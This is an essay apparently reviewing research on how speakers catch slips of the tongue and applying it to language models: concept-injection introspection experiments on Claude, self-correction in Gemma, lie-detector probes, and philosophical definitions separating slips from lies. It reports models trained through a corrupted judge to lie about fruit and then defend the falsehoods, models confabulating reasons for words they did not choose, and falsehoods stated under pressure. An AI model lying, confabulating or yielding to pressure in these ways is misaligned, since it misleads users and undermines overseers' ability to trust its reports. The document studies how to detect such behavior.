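Levelt gives the example of a speaker who was describing a route through a network of colored nodes and said "to the ye- to the orange node". He proposed that speakers check their own speech with the same system they use to understand other people. In the outer loop, they listen to what they have said. In the inner loop, they check a word before saying it:

1. The speaker prepares the sounds of "yellow".
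2. The prepared sounds reach the comprehension system before the speaker says them.
3. The comprehension system identifies the word and its meaning.
4. The speaker compares that meaning with the intended one, orange, and finds a mismatch.
5. The speaker stops and starts again.

The main evidence for an inner loop is how quickly speakers interrupt themselves. Gauvin and Hartsuiker estimate that hearing an error, recognizing it and stopping takes 350 to 400 milliseconds. But many interruptions come only about 140 milliseconds after the wrong word begins, so those speakers can't have waited to hear it. People also notice errors even when loud noise masks their own voice.

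Interruption times have a second peak about 500 milliseconds after the first. Although the delay suggests the outer loop, speakers must have had some other way to detect these errors, because they caught just as many when noise masked their voices in an experiment by Sieb Nooteboom and Hugo Quené.

The inner loop may be too slow as well. Pickering and Garrod calculate that it would have at most 145 milliseconds before speech begins, and understanding a word takes at least that long. Speakers might gain time by preparing words further ahead. Talking faster should then make errors harder to correct, but people who talk faster correct themselves more quickly.

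### The taboo-word experiment

Michael Motley and his colleagues looked for errors that people catch before speaking. They used the SLIP technique with word pairs that become rude when people swap the first sounds, such as "tool kits", and with neutral pairs, such as "tool carts". They also measured skin changes that accompany emotional arousal.

Roelofs (2020) recounts in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* that participants swapped sounds less often when the result would be rude, but their skin response was stronger. Gauvin and Hartsuiker add that the response rose even when participants made no slip. The usual explanation is that they formed the rude phrase in inner speech, reacted to it and stopped themselves from saying it.

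The skin response does not show how close the participant came to saying the rude phrase. A participant might read "tool kits", notice what it could turn into and become nervous without ever being about to say the rude version. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people check for embarrassing phrases than that they had planned to say one.

### Detecting an error from conflict

In 2011 Nazbanou Nozari, Gary Dell and Myrna Schwartz proposed that people can detect an error without comparing the word to a target. They built on Dell's spreading-activation model, which selects the most active word. Their monitor measures how much more active that word is than the next most active one. A small difference means high conflict, and if the conflict passes a set criterion, the monitor flags the word as a probable error. It applies the same test when the model selects sounds.

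The invented numbers from the earlier example of naming a cat show how this works:

| Run | Winner | Runner-up | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | cat, 0.255 | rat, 0.176 | 0.079 |
| With noise that favors "dog" | dog, 0.220 | cat, 0.205 | 0.015 |

If the monitor flags any word that wins by less than 0.03, it accepts "cat" on the first run and flags "dog" on the second. It would also raise a false alarm on a run where "cat" won by only 0.02. In simulations by Nozari and her colleagues, one criterion caught about half the errors and flagged fewer than 1 percent of the correct words.

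Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, compares this monitor to a smoke detector, which responds to smoke without any information about fires. She points out that people with aphasia often reject a word without offering another. This was much more common after errors in meaning (38 percent) than after errors in sound (8 percent). She also cites a patient who correctly said the word he was attempting, "igloo", but kept trying. If he had been comparing each attempt with a clear target, he should have stopped.

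The conflict account better explains how people notice errors than how they correct them. Pickering and Garrod object that speakers can't tell from a conflict signal which word to say instead. One possible answer is that the right word remains highly active after the error, as "cat" does in the example, so the speaker can say it next. In Pickering and Garrod's own theory, speakers predict features of a word before they produce it. Someone about to say "orange" predicts a vowel at the start, and "ye-" doesn't match that prediction.

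### The dispute between Roelofs and Nozari

Roelofs, who helped develop the WEAVER++ model, defends the perceptual loop. He and Nozari agree that people can catch errors by listening to their own voice, but they disagree about how people catch errors before speaking.

Critics of the inner loop say that if people listened to both their planned and their spoken words, they would hear an echo. Roelofs replies that planned words lack the acoustic detail of real speech, and that people can search a planned word for a particular sound while counting aloud. Nozari notes that counting slowed them by an average of 62 milliseconds. In his rejoinder, *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking* (2020), Roelofs accepts that counting interferes with the task but points out that people can still do it. He seems right on this point, since a delay does not show that people can't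 monitor planned speech while talking.

The evidence from brain damage is harder to interpret. If people check their speech with the comprehension system, those who understand speech poorly should also miss their own errors. But some patients understand others well and still miss their own errors, while one woman who had lost almost all ability to understand speech corrected many of her sound errors. Roelofs answers that speakers must also compare the word with what they intended, and that damage can affect this comparison alone. He adds that the inner loop may survive when a person can no longer process sounds from outside. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test because it now allows either ability to fail without the other.

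Nozari relies on a more specific result from 29 people with aphasia. The estimated strength of each person's links between meanings and words predicted how many errors in meaning they noticed, and the strength of their links between words and sounds predicted how many errors in sound they noticed. Roelofs objects that these people had already spoken, so they may have noticed their errors by hearing them. The results of Mandal and colleagues don't clearly favor either side. Noticing errors in meaning was related to understanding single words, as Roelofs would expect, but noticing errors in sound was related to fluency and general mental control.

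Roelofs and Nozari also disagree about a brain signal that appears 50 to 150 milliseconds after a person starts a wrong response. Nozari stresses that it occurs even when people are unaware of the error, while Roelofs cites a review that linked a larger signal to awareness. Both could be right, in which case the brain can register an error that the person never notices.

The main difference between the two theories for deciding whether an error is a slip is that Roelofs's monitor needs a record of what the speaker intended and Nozari's does not. Nozari raises a problem for monitors that compare a word with a target at the same stage of planning, which is that they don't explain why the speaker didn't say the right word if it was available there. If she is right, noticing an error ("dog... no") is weaker evidence of a target than correcting it ("dog, I mean cat"), because only the correction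 identifies the target.

### A word that Claude did not choose

Language models can also deny producing a word that appears in their replies. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models, made by his employer Anthropic, could distinguish words they had produced from words someone else had inserted into their replies.

Lindsey gave Claude a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word it thought of when reading it. He filled in Claude's reply himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude typically called it an accident.

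He then repeated the test after altering the model's hidden states. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded the hidden state just before the model answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for 100 other words. He added this pattern, v, to the hidden states at the sentence's tokens, which came before the forced word:

h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the original hidden state at one layer, and α is the strength of the injection. With the pattern added, Claude often accepted "bread" as its intended word.

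Lindsey used 50 random pairings of a sentence and a forced word. He had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each reply disowned the word, and defined the apology rate as the share of replies that did. In Claude Opus 4.1, this rate fell significantly when he injected the matching pattern at layers slightly past the middle of the network.

Three checks make the result more convincing. Lindsey injected patterns for unrelated words to make sure the effect depended on the match and not just on disturbing the model. He also checked that the model could still copy the sentence, which showed that the injection had not simply replaced what it read. Finally, he injected the matching pattern after the forced word, during the question about whether it was an accident, and the apology rate did not fall in the same way. The pattern for "bread" therefore had to be present before the word appeared,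 not just while the model was answering.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones. Lindsey compared the models by each one's largest drop across all layers and five strengths. Choosing the setting with the largest drop exaggerates the effect, so the smallest effects may be due to chance.

When Claude accepted a forced word, it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example, the reason was plausible and the model stood by it, but in the "bread" example, the model accepted the word as its own, gave a strained explanation and then backed away from it.

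People can be fooled in a similar way. Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe a study in which participants named colors and sometimes heard a different word in their headphones, such as "grey" when they had said "green". The participants detected about 73 percent of the swaps but sometimes accepted the substituted word as their own.

### What the forced word shows about intention

Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word in its reply with its earlier prediction of what it would say. If so, the model keeps a record of its planned output and can check its reply against that record, and a slip requires both.

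The model may only test whether a word is related to something in its earlier hidden states, which would also explain the results. After one of Lindsey's sentences, "Fresh bread was baking in the oven," "bread" would be a reasonable reply even if the model had been about to produce "oven". Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by injecting a related concept, such as "flour", and testing whether the model still accepts "bread". If it does, it is probably checking for a loose association rather than the particular word it had planned.

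A larger problem in applying the result to slips is that the model did not produce the forced word, whereas in a slip the speaker's own planning goes wrong. In Ding and Zhang's smoking example, "No" had a higher score than "Yes" at the end of the model's calculation. If the model compared its answer with its own prediction, the two would match. Such a check could catch an unlikely token drawn at random, but not a wrong answer that the model ranked first.

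### Noticing an anomaly without identifying it

In another experiment, Lindsey told Claude that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

One of its replies looked much like a person correcting a slip. The model first denied detecting anything and began describing its state as "my typical amphitheaters". It then broke off with "wait, that's odd" and correctly named amphitheaters as the injected concept. Nobody had asked it to check that sentence, although it had been prompted to expect an intrusion.

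Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the same test with 821 concepts on two large models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its most sensitive layer, Qwen3 reported an injection in 54 percent of its usable replies, but it named the right concept in no more than 14 percent at any layer. Of the wrong concepts it named, 75 percent were "apple".

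The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things with no clear relation to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is. On this view, a model names the right concept mainly because the injection makes it more likely to mention that concept.

Some of the apparent detection comes from a tendency to answer yes. At one setting that worked well, Qwen3 also reported in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than either of these, so the tendency does not explain the whole effect. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

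The remaining effect resembles Nozari's smoke detector, because the model detects a problem without identifying it. That isn't enough to explain the forced-word experiment, where Claude's answer depended on whether the injected concept matched the word. The two effects were also strongest at different layers in Opus 4.1, so they probably depend on different mechanisms.

### Which errors a model can fix

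In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models made themselves, rather than using artificial injected patterns or forced words. They gave 7,227 trivia questions to Google's Gemma 3 27B, showed it each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and then had it answer again.

Gemma first answered 75.5 percent of the questions correctly. When asked to check its answers, it accepted 98 percent of the right ones but also 68 percent of the wrong ones. It nearly always changed the answers it rejected. Overall, it changed 856 of its roughly 1,770 wrong answers, but only about a third of the new answers were right. Its final accuracy was 79.2 percent.

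Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers had supplied than wrong answers of its own. People also catch more errors in other people's speech than in their own. Gemma may have done worse on its own wrong answers partly because they were answers it was already likely to give.

Before the check, the researchers asked Gemma how confident it was in each answer. Among the wrong answers, its stated confidence predicted, with an AUC of 0.74, which ones it would reject. The probability it had given to the answer's tokens predicted this no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.48.

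On the conflict account, a model could detect an error using only the scores that produced its answer, because an answer that scores only slightly higher than its rivals may be wrong. Kumaran and colleagues argue that these scores are not enough, since under greedy decoding the chosen answer always has the highest score. Gemma's token probabilities predicted whether an answer was right slightly better than its stated confidence did (AUCs of 0.76 and 0.74). But when Gemma judged its own wrong answers, its judgments did not follow these probabilities.

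The verdicts were much more closely related to the hidden state at the line break just after the answer. A probe on this state predicted, with an AUC of 0.96, which errors Gemma would reject. The line break comes before the request to check the answer, so the model had already computed most of what determined its verdict.

The same hidden state contained some information about whether a new answer would be right. Among the 856 changed answers, a probe predicted which were right with an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.52 for stated confidence. The researchers conclude that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error. This signal was weak for Gemma's own answers but stronger in Qwen2.5-7B, with an AUC of 0.77.

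To test whether Gemma uses the state at the line break, Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the answer's tokens, which almost removed the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring only that state brought back about 74 percent of the ability. Removing it from an otherwise intact run had no effect, apparently because the answer's last token carries the same information.

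These corrections are weak evidence that Gemma encoded the right answer the first time. Kumaran and colleagues compare the process to recall and recognition. The model first recalls an answer, then evaluates it in a separate calculation that may help it find a better one. A speaker who says "dog, I mean cat" goes back to a word they already meant to say, whereas Gemma may have made a second attempt with more information. Most of its second attempts were wrong.

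### Corrections that nobody asks for

Gemma checked its answers because the researchers asked it to, whereas the people with aphasia pointed out their errors unprompted. Models that reason in writing also sometimes stop, write "wait" and revise a step without being asked. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that these models have learned to act on the same internal signal, but they did not test this.

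Madhusudan and colleagues found that models can abandon right answers when they revise their reasoning, so the frequency of revisions would not show how well a model catches errors. A more informative measure would be how often a model departs from a result it has already written and then returns to it unprompted.

When Claude Sonnet 4 worked out "True" but answered "False" in the logic problems that Rao and colleagues studied, it did not correct the error, although it could read the same working correctly in a new conversation. We would expect this from an unnoticed slip, but also from a final answer that the model never based on its working.

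### An outer loop and a possible inner one

A language model has something much like Levelt's outer loop, because it processes each token of its own output along with the rest of the text. It also has an advantage over a person listening to their own voice, because its attention blocks can use hidden states from earlier positions, including some of those that led to the token. If Lindsey is right, the model uses these states to determine whether it meant to say a word.

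This loop starts only after the program has chosen a token, at the end of a pass through the layers. An ordinary model therefore can't select a word, examine it and withdraw it before it appears in the text. Any earlier check would have to happen within the pass, with later layers acting on what earlier layers have computed.

Lederman and Mahowald found a possible case of a model correcting itself away from the right answer. In trials where the model wrongly denied that anyone had injected a thought, they applied the final readout to its intermediate layers. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the late layers then reduced it. A general push towards "yes" does not explain the rise, because injections lowered this ratio on ordinary questions whose answer was no. The late layers seem to have suppressed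 evidence for the right answer, although "yes" may never have been more probable than "no", even after a thousandfold increase in the ratio.

Written reasoning is a more practical candidate for an inner loop. A model can draft an answer, reread it and change it before starting its reply, much as a speaker can rehearse a sentence silently. But the model has to write the draft as tokens before it can reread it, so the process is really an outer loop that looks like an inner one to the listener.

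The closest counterpart to the repair "to the ye- to the orange node" would be a model that settles on "Yes" in its reasoning, begins its reply with "No" and then corrects itself without being asked. Researchers could then change the "Yes" in the reasoning to "No" and rerun the reply from its first word. If the model no longer corrected itself, the original correction depended on the answer in its reasoning.

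## When a wrong answer is a slip, a lie or neither

Suppose a speaker says "The capital of Australia is Sydney", stops, and adds "I mean Canberra". People wouldn't call the first sentence a lie, because the speaker never meant to tell anyone that the capital is Sydney. But it meets most of the requirements in the traditional definition of lying, since the speaker believed it was false while saying it and the listener might have believed it was true. Some definitions of honesty for language models leave out what the speaker meant, so errors of this kind count as dishonest under them.

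### What a speaker who slips has said

During his 2004 US presidential campaign, John Kerry slipped in a speech and said "wasabi" instead of "Wahhabi", the name of a Muslim fundamentalist sect. Elmar Unnsteinsson's *A Gricean theory of malaprops* (2017) uses the case to compare two views of what such a speaker says. Suppose the sentence was "Wasabi is a dangerous sect". Marga Reimer defends the view that the conventions of English settle what Kerry said, which would mean he said something about wasabi without meaning it. Unnsteinsson holds that what people say depends on what they intend to communicate. Kerry planned to utter "Wahhabi" and mispronounced it, so on this view he said something about the sect.

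If Unnsteinsson is right, Kerry said what he believed and can't have lied. But if Reimer is right, Kerry said something he believed to be false, so a definition of lying needs another way to exempt him. Jennifer Saul uses a list of exceptions. Her definition, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, is that people lie if they say something they believe to be false in a setting where they take themselves to be vouching for its truth. It exempts "the victim of linguistic error/malapropism", along with metaphor, hyperbole and irony, which correctly rules out slips but doesn't explain why they aren't lies.

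According to Don Fallis's *What is Lying?*, people lie when they say what they believe to be false while believing that a norm against doing so is in effect. The speaker who said "Sydney" believed that the norm was in effect. Under this definition, the slip is a lie unless "saying" something requires meaning it.

Definitions based on assertion come closer to an explanation. *Lying and Asserting* (Stokke, 2013) defines lying as asserting something one believes to be false, and explains assertion in terms of common ground, roughly what the people in a conversation accept for its purposes. In Marsili's summary of the account, a speaker asserts something by saying it and thereby proposing to add it to the common ground. The speaker who slipped wanted to add that the capital is Canberra. If proposing something requires an intention to propose it, that speaker did not assert that the capital is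 Sydney.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a definition by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan under which even making a statement requires an intention. The speaker has to utter an expression with the aim of getting the hearer to believe that the speaker meant to use it in one of its standard senses. Someone who says "Sydney" by accident has no such aim for that word. On this definition, the slip is not a statement that the capital is Sydney, so it can't be a lying statement.

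Donald Davidson's *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* discusses how easily people understand a wrong word. A listener who hears "Lead the way and we'll precede" knows at once what the speaker means. Davidson uses "first meaning" for what a hearer has to grasp first in interpreting an utterance, and he identifies it through the speaker's intentions. In a malapropism, he writes, the intended meaning seems to take over from the standard one. But he accepts that people can't mean just anything by a word, because they can't intend to be understood in a way they think impossible.

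Saying "Sydney" for "Canberra" is a harder case than Davidson's examples. The words sound nothing alike and the sentence makes sense, so the listener gets no hint of an error. What the words meant on that occasion is debatable, but the speaker did not intend to tell anyone that Australia's capital is Sydney.

### Acting without doing what one meant to do

Someone who makes a slip of the tongue is still talking on purpose. Santiago Amaya's *Out of Habit* describes people who slip as acting with an intention but inadvertently doing something else, such as writing the wrong year on a check in early January. The person means to write the check but does not mean to write that year. Amaya considers such cases a problem for theories in which beliefs guide every intentional action, since the person presumably knows what year it is, but that knowledge doesn't guide what they write.

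In *The Argument from Slips*, Amaya compares slips to perceptual illusions. Slips happen to people who are competent and willing, and a slip seems no different from a success to the person acting. This helps explain why speakers can be surprised to learn which word they said. Liars are not usually surprised by the wording of their lies.

Amaya also proposes, in *Slip-Proof Actions*, that a person's basic actions are those in which that person cannot slip. Saying "Canberra" is not basic by this test, because a speaker can intend to say it and say something else. The same idea narrows down where a language model could slip. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, barring a hardware fault, so any slip must happen earlier, while the model is computing the scores.

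### Disbelief that has nothing to do with the statement

A speaker can also say something they believe to be false without either lying or making a slip. Jessica Pepp, in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think*, imagines an anxious dinner host who has taken trouble over the vegetarian dishes because his guest Isaac is a vegetarian. The host notices that the other guests keep failing to pass Isaac the steak. Worried that Isaac feels left out, he says, "Isaac might like some meat."

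The host knows that Isaac doesn't eat meat, and may even be thinking about it as he speaks. He says exactly the words he means to say, so this is not a slip of the tongue. He isn't lying either; he has failed to connect two thoughts. Pepp concludes that a person can say one thing and believe the opposite without lying. To be a lie, the statement also has to be tied to the thinking that motivates and sustains it.

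She finds it surprisingly hard to say what the tie is. The proposal that liars intend to say something false fits someone who is hiding a friend from the guards, for whom almost any false location will do, but not someone who boasts of having earned a PhD at the age of ten. The boaster would be delighted if the claim were true. Its falsehood isn't part of the boaster's aim, just as wearing out one's sneakers isn't part of the aim of running a marathon.

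Another proposal is that lying requires believing that one's statement is false. Pepp's counterexample is a jewel thief who wrongly thinks her interrogators have given her a truth serum that makes true statements seem false to her as she speaks. She tries to name a wrong hiding place and succeeds, but thinks she has probably given away the right one. She has lied without believing that her statement was false.

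Pepp doesn't arrive at a full definition, and suspects that nobody will without a better theory of intentional action. Her cases are still useful for sorting errors:

| Case | The speaker has information that the words are false | The speaker meant to assert them | The speaker took their falsehood into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" for "Canberra" | Yes | No | No |
| The anxious host | Yes | Yes | No |
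| The PhD at ten | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the boaster lies. The host's error matters for language models because it shows that a speaker who has the right information and means to say the wrong thing may be neither lying nor slipping.

### Honesty as a match between output and hidden state

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, describes a common way to look for dishonesty inside models. Researchers train a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, then treat an output as deceptive if the probe indicates that the model represents it as false. By this standard, a model is honest as long as its outputs agree with its internal representations.

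By this definition, every readout failure in which the probe finds the right answer is dishonest. In Ding and Zhang's smoking example, the model's No contradicts the Yes that the probe found, which is all the definition requires. The anxious host and a person who says "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" would be dishonest too.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are lies, 40 are readout failures, and 950 agree with what the model represents as true. A probe that perfectly detected disagreement would flag 50 answers, and 40 of them would not be lies. Real probes also flag some honest answers. One that Berger trained for Llama 3.1 8B flagged 83.5 percent of false answers and 7.2 percent of honest ones. At those rates, if it flagged readout failures as often as lies, it would flag about 110 of the 1,000 answers, and about 8 of those would be lies.

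Berger ran ready-made false answers through each model instead of having the model generate them, so the test also differs from catching a model in a lie. The 83.5 percent figure measures how well the probe recognizes false sentences, regardless of who wrote them or why.

The definition also excludes some deception. Berger gives the example of a witness named Bronston, who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but did not mention that he had had one too. An earlier version of the Llama probe, which Berger trained on single statements, flagged only 53.6 percent of such misleading answers. Training on short dialogues raised the figure to 74.2 percent.

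A definition closer to the human one would call an output dishonest only if it meets three conditions:

1. The model's hidden states represent the output as false.
2. The output is the answer the model was on course to give.
3. The process that chose the output took its falsehood into account.

The second condition, the counterpart of an intended assertion, keeps slips from counting as lies, but it may not do the same for the smoking example. If the model was on course to answer No from the beginning, then No was its intended answer, and the first two conditions hold. Only the third condition then distinguishes the model from a liar, as it distinguishes the host from the boaster.

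The stricter definition is much harder to apply. A researcher can check the first condition with a probe, but the other two require evidence of how the model arrived at its answer. The definition also gives developers an easy excuse, since they could describe any embarrassing falsehood as unintended. Researchers could limit both problems by treating a mismatch as a reason to investigate and using the other two conditions to interpret what they find.

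### Finding lies from behavior alone

In 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues proposed a definition of lying that needs no probe. They call a model's answer to a direct question its stated belief. Its revealed belief is what its choices imply, such as whether it suggests a banana or an apple to someone who needs potassium. They find its accepted belief by changing the text the model is reading and seeing how its answers change. A model lies if its stated belief is false and conflicts with its revealed or accepted belief.

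To produce lies, researchers trained a judge model on labels that were wrong for every question about fruit, then trained other models to give answers the judge would rate as true. After reading that apples are low in potassium, a version of GPT-3.5 trained this way answered that they are high in it. After reading that apples are high in potassium, it answered that they are not a good source. The model could hardly have contradicted both texts without using the information in them.

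The same check can also class other errors as lies. Suppose a model understands the text but swaps the labels "A" and "B" whenever it answers. Its answers would also change with the text and contradict it each time, so the check would class the model as a liar, although its error is closer to misreading a ballot. A model that always answers YES would give the same answer to both texts. Hofstätter and colleagues treat this as no evidence about the model's beliefs, which seems right.

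But changing the text reveals only lies that are meant to be false, so it would also miss the boaster, who just accepts that the claim may be false. The boaster claims to have earned a PhD at ten whether or not it is true. A model instructed to call a product safe might likewise do so whatever is in the safety report.

For such cases, Hofstätter and colleagues rely instead on the model's choices to infer what it believes, but these choices can conflict. Their model asserted that bananas are green. When asked to suggest a fruit that a child who loved yellow could paint, it chose an apple, which fits a false belief about bananas. But when asked to suggest something to add yellow to a still life, it chose a banana, which fits a lie.

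### Whether a model can intend anything

If language models have no intentions, they can neither lie nor slip, so the distinction may seem irrelevant to them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein give this objection some support. They argue that models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether models also have dispositions to act that are stable enough to count as beliefs, desires and intentions.

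However, a slip may require less than a human intention. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* defines stand-ins for belief and desire by how they affect behavior. Together, the two states must cause behavior that tends to bring about what the system "desires" if what it "believes" is true, and it must be possible to change the behavior by changing either state separately. A thermostat qualifies because its temperature reading and its setting both affect whether it turns on the heat. Having parts that serve a purpose, as a table's legs do, isn't enough to qualify.

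Thormann takes a state's function to be what design, training or some other process of selection shaped it to do. A state can therefore keep its function even when it fails to perform it, as a thermostat's setting does when the switch sticks. On this account, a model's target could be defined by its function, as a state that training shaped to determine the answer and that normally does so. When researchers altered this state, the answer would change to match. The model would slip when the state encoded one answer and the output gave another.

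This notion alone is too broad, because it would count a thermostat's stuck switch as a slip, though people call that a fault. A speaker who slips can usually recognize that the wrong word isn't the one they meant. It seems reasonable to require that a model similarly be able to detect when its output doesn't match its target, even if it misses some cases.

Deception requires more than a slip does. In Thormann's definition, the system has to "desire" that the listener believe something false and "believe" that its behavior will have this effect. The definition explicitly excludes a model that has learned from internet forums the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists. It also excludes flattery that a model produces as a trained reflex. So a model could have a target and miss it without having any states about what its listeners believe.

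### Whether probes measure belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, tested two well-known methods for measuring what models believe and found that both failed to generalize "in very basic ways". They also argue that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to work even if models have beliefs. In Berger's results, the probes for Llama were about 90 percent accurate on new statements, but those for Mistral were only 61 to 66 percent accurate.

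Thormann summarizes Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements for counting a model's internal states as beliefs. The states should be accurate where the model is competent, they should be consistent with one another, they should take a similar form across subjects (uniformity), and the model should use them. Ding and Zhang's probe does well on accuracy but worse on uniformity, since it transferred poorly to other wordings. Whether the model used the encoded answer is unsettled.

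Even a probe that did measure belief might measure the wrong one. Pepp discusses a British professor who has concluded from the evidence that foreign degrees are just as good as British ones, but whose hiring decisions show that, deep down, she thinks British degrees are superior. If she tells a journalist that foreign degrees are just as good, she is sincere, although her statement conflicts with the belief her decisions reveal. Likewise, a model's hidden states could contain one answer while everything that normally controls its answers supports another.

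This objection weakens the case for a lie and the case for a slip equally, because both depend on the model having had a different answer. It doesn't affect cases in which the model wrote that answer down, since no probe is needed to find it. For example, Claude worked out "True" in its text and then answered "False".

### Whether "slip" excuses too much

Calling an error a slip suggests that it was an accident, which would be misleading if developers had rewarded the error in training. Hofstätter and colleagues' models gave false answers about fruit because the judge rewarded those answers, so a developer who called them slips would be hiding the cause.

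Under the functional definition, this case is not a slip. If a state's function is what training shaped it to do, an answer that training specifically favored is not a malfunction. It is less clear whether reverting to common sense is a slip, because training rewards models both for predicting ordinary text and for following instructions. Human habits are similarly mixed. Years of practice taught the driver to take the usual road home, but taking it is still a slip on an evening when the driver means to stop for fish.

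Someone can also be at fault for a wrong answer that isn't a lie. Suppose a pharmacist means to write 10 milligrams on a label and writes 100. The pharmacist hasn't lied, but the patient may still blame the pharmacist for not checking the label, and the pharmacy for having no second check. Amaya and the philosopher John Doris have argued that it is often reasonable to hold people responsible for such mistakes when they have no excuse, even if no moral defect explains the mistake. A model's developers are like the pharmacy. If they know that a model gets one answer in a hundred wrong in this way, they are responsible for deciding whether to release it and what checks to add.

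### Four tests

Researchers could try to separate slips from lies by checking four things about a wrong answer. None of them is enough alone.

**Does the error depend on incentives or audience?** People lie for reasons, so they tend to stop when the reason disappears. The person who misleads the guards would tell another friend the truth. The MASK benchmark (2025) applies this idea to language models by pressuring a model to say something false and separately asking it neutral questions. If the model gives the same false answer to the neutral questions, the benchmark counts the answer as inaccurate instead of dishonest.

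But a prompt that adds pressure also changes the wording, and Villuri and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can shift a model's margins enough to change its answers. Researchers therefore need a control prompt of similar length and style that gives the model no reason to say anything false. Lies also don't always depend on incentives. Pepp describes someone who tells a neighbor about having coffee with the Queen simply because they enjoy lying.

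**Does the error persist when the model tries again?** An error that comes from random sampling will usually disappear, but one that comes from a large threshold offset will not. This test does little to identify lies, because a liar may repeat a story for years. Some slips persist too. Reimer had a colleague who regularly said "obtuse" when he meant "abstruse". The repetition alone would not show whether he misunderstood the word or knew what it meant and kept slipping.

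**Does the error disappear when the answer format changes?** If a model is wrong when it has to answer YES or NO but right when it has to choose between two descriptions, the format may be causing the error. A lie should usually persist, because someone who wants to hide the truth will also pick the false description. But the new format may make the question easier or give the model new information. An error that depends on the format may also not be a slip, because the model may have misunderstood how to give its answer, like a voter who misreads a ballot.

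**Does the model withdraw the answer when questioned?** Reimer expects that people who learn they used the wrong word will agree that they said something other than what they intended. Hofstätter and colleagues' fruit models instead stood by their wrong answers. One answered that apples are square and, when asked whether it was sure, replied, "Yes, apples are definitely square," although nobody had trained it to defend its answers.

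People can falsely claim to have misspoken, and models sometimes retract answers too easily. When researchers gave the same kind of model the correct answer that apples are round and asked whether it was sure, it apologized and retracted the answer. The useful measure is how much more often a model retracts its wrong answers than its right ones. The evidence for a slip is stronger if the model also supplies the answer it meant to give, without a hint.

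### Four cases

The table gives the results one would expect from each test. Researchers have observed only some of them.

| Case | Depends on incentives | Persists | Disappears in another format | Disowned on review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unlucky sampled token | No | Rarely | Usually, as on any retry | Often | A slip in a limited sense |
| A model that always says YES | No | Yes | Mostly | Uninformative | Neither |
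| A reversion to common sense | Probably not | Unknown | In one test | Unknown | Not a lie, possibly a slip |
| A falsehood told under pressure | Yes | While the pressure lasts | No | Not while the pressure lasts | The closest to a lie |

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 90 percent, but the program that randomly draws its tokens picks "Sydney". If we treat the model and the program as one system, that system made a slip, because it favored the right answer and gave a wrong one. The model alone did not slip, since its part of the process was correct. Only the token "Sydney" counts as a slip. If the model goes on to explain why Sydney is the capital, the explanation is a new error, like that of a speaker who misspeaks and then defends the mistake.

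Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logic question, much like a judge who convicts everyone because he requires too little evidence. The judge intends each verdict and isn't hiding a different one, so he is neither slipping nor lying. Asking such a model to review its answers would be pointless, because it might well say YES to both "Was that right?" and "Was that wrong?"

The smoking example is the hardest to classify. The model may have answered a question about the real world, where smoking does not prevent cancer. In that case its No was true but answered the wrong question. The matching definition is also ambiguous here. In the story, the right answer is Yes, but a model may represent "smoking prevents lung cancer" as false of the real world, so a probe for real-world truth could flag the correct answer as a lie. Stokke's account avoids this problem because people discussing a story can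 accept its premises for the conversation without believing them.

If the model understood that the question was about the story, its No was either a slip or an error like the host's. It was a slip if the model was going to say Yes and a habitual No displaced it. It was an error like the host's if the model had the information from the story but never used it to answer. Ding and Zhang's experiments do not show which it was. Their findings do count against a lie, since nothing in the task gave the model a reason to mislead anyone.

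A falsehood told under pressure is different because the model gives the right answer when the pressure is gone. Like a lie, the wrong answer depends on what the model stands to gain or what its instructions favor. But the model may not be lying. It may be playing a part that its instructions assigned, and an actor who delivers a false line is not lying to the audience. Or it may have a trained reflex to agree with whoever is pressuring it, without representing what that person will believe.

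Researchers could help rule out a reflex to agree, or role-playing, by varying the audience. They could give a model the same instructions to protect a company's reputation and change only whether the person asking can check the facts. A model that was agreeing by reflex or playing a role should state the falsehood about equally often in both conditions. If the model told the truth to people who could check and the falsehood to people who couldn't, it would be adjusting its statements to what each listener was likely to believe.
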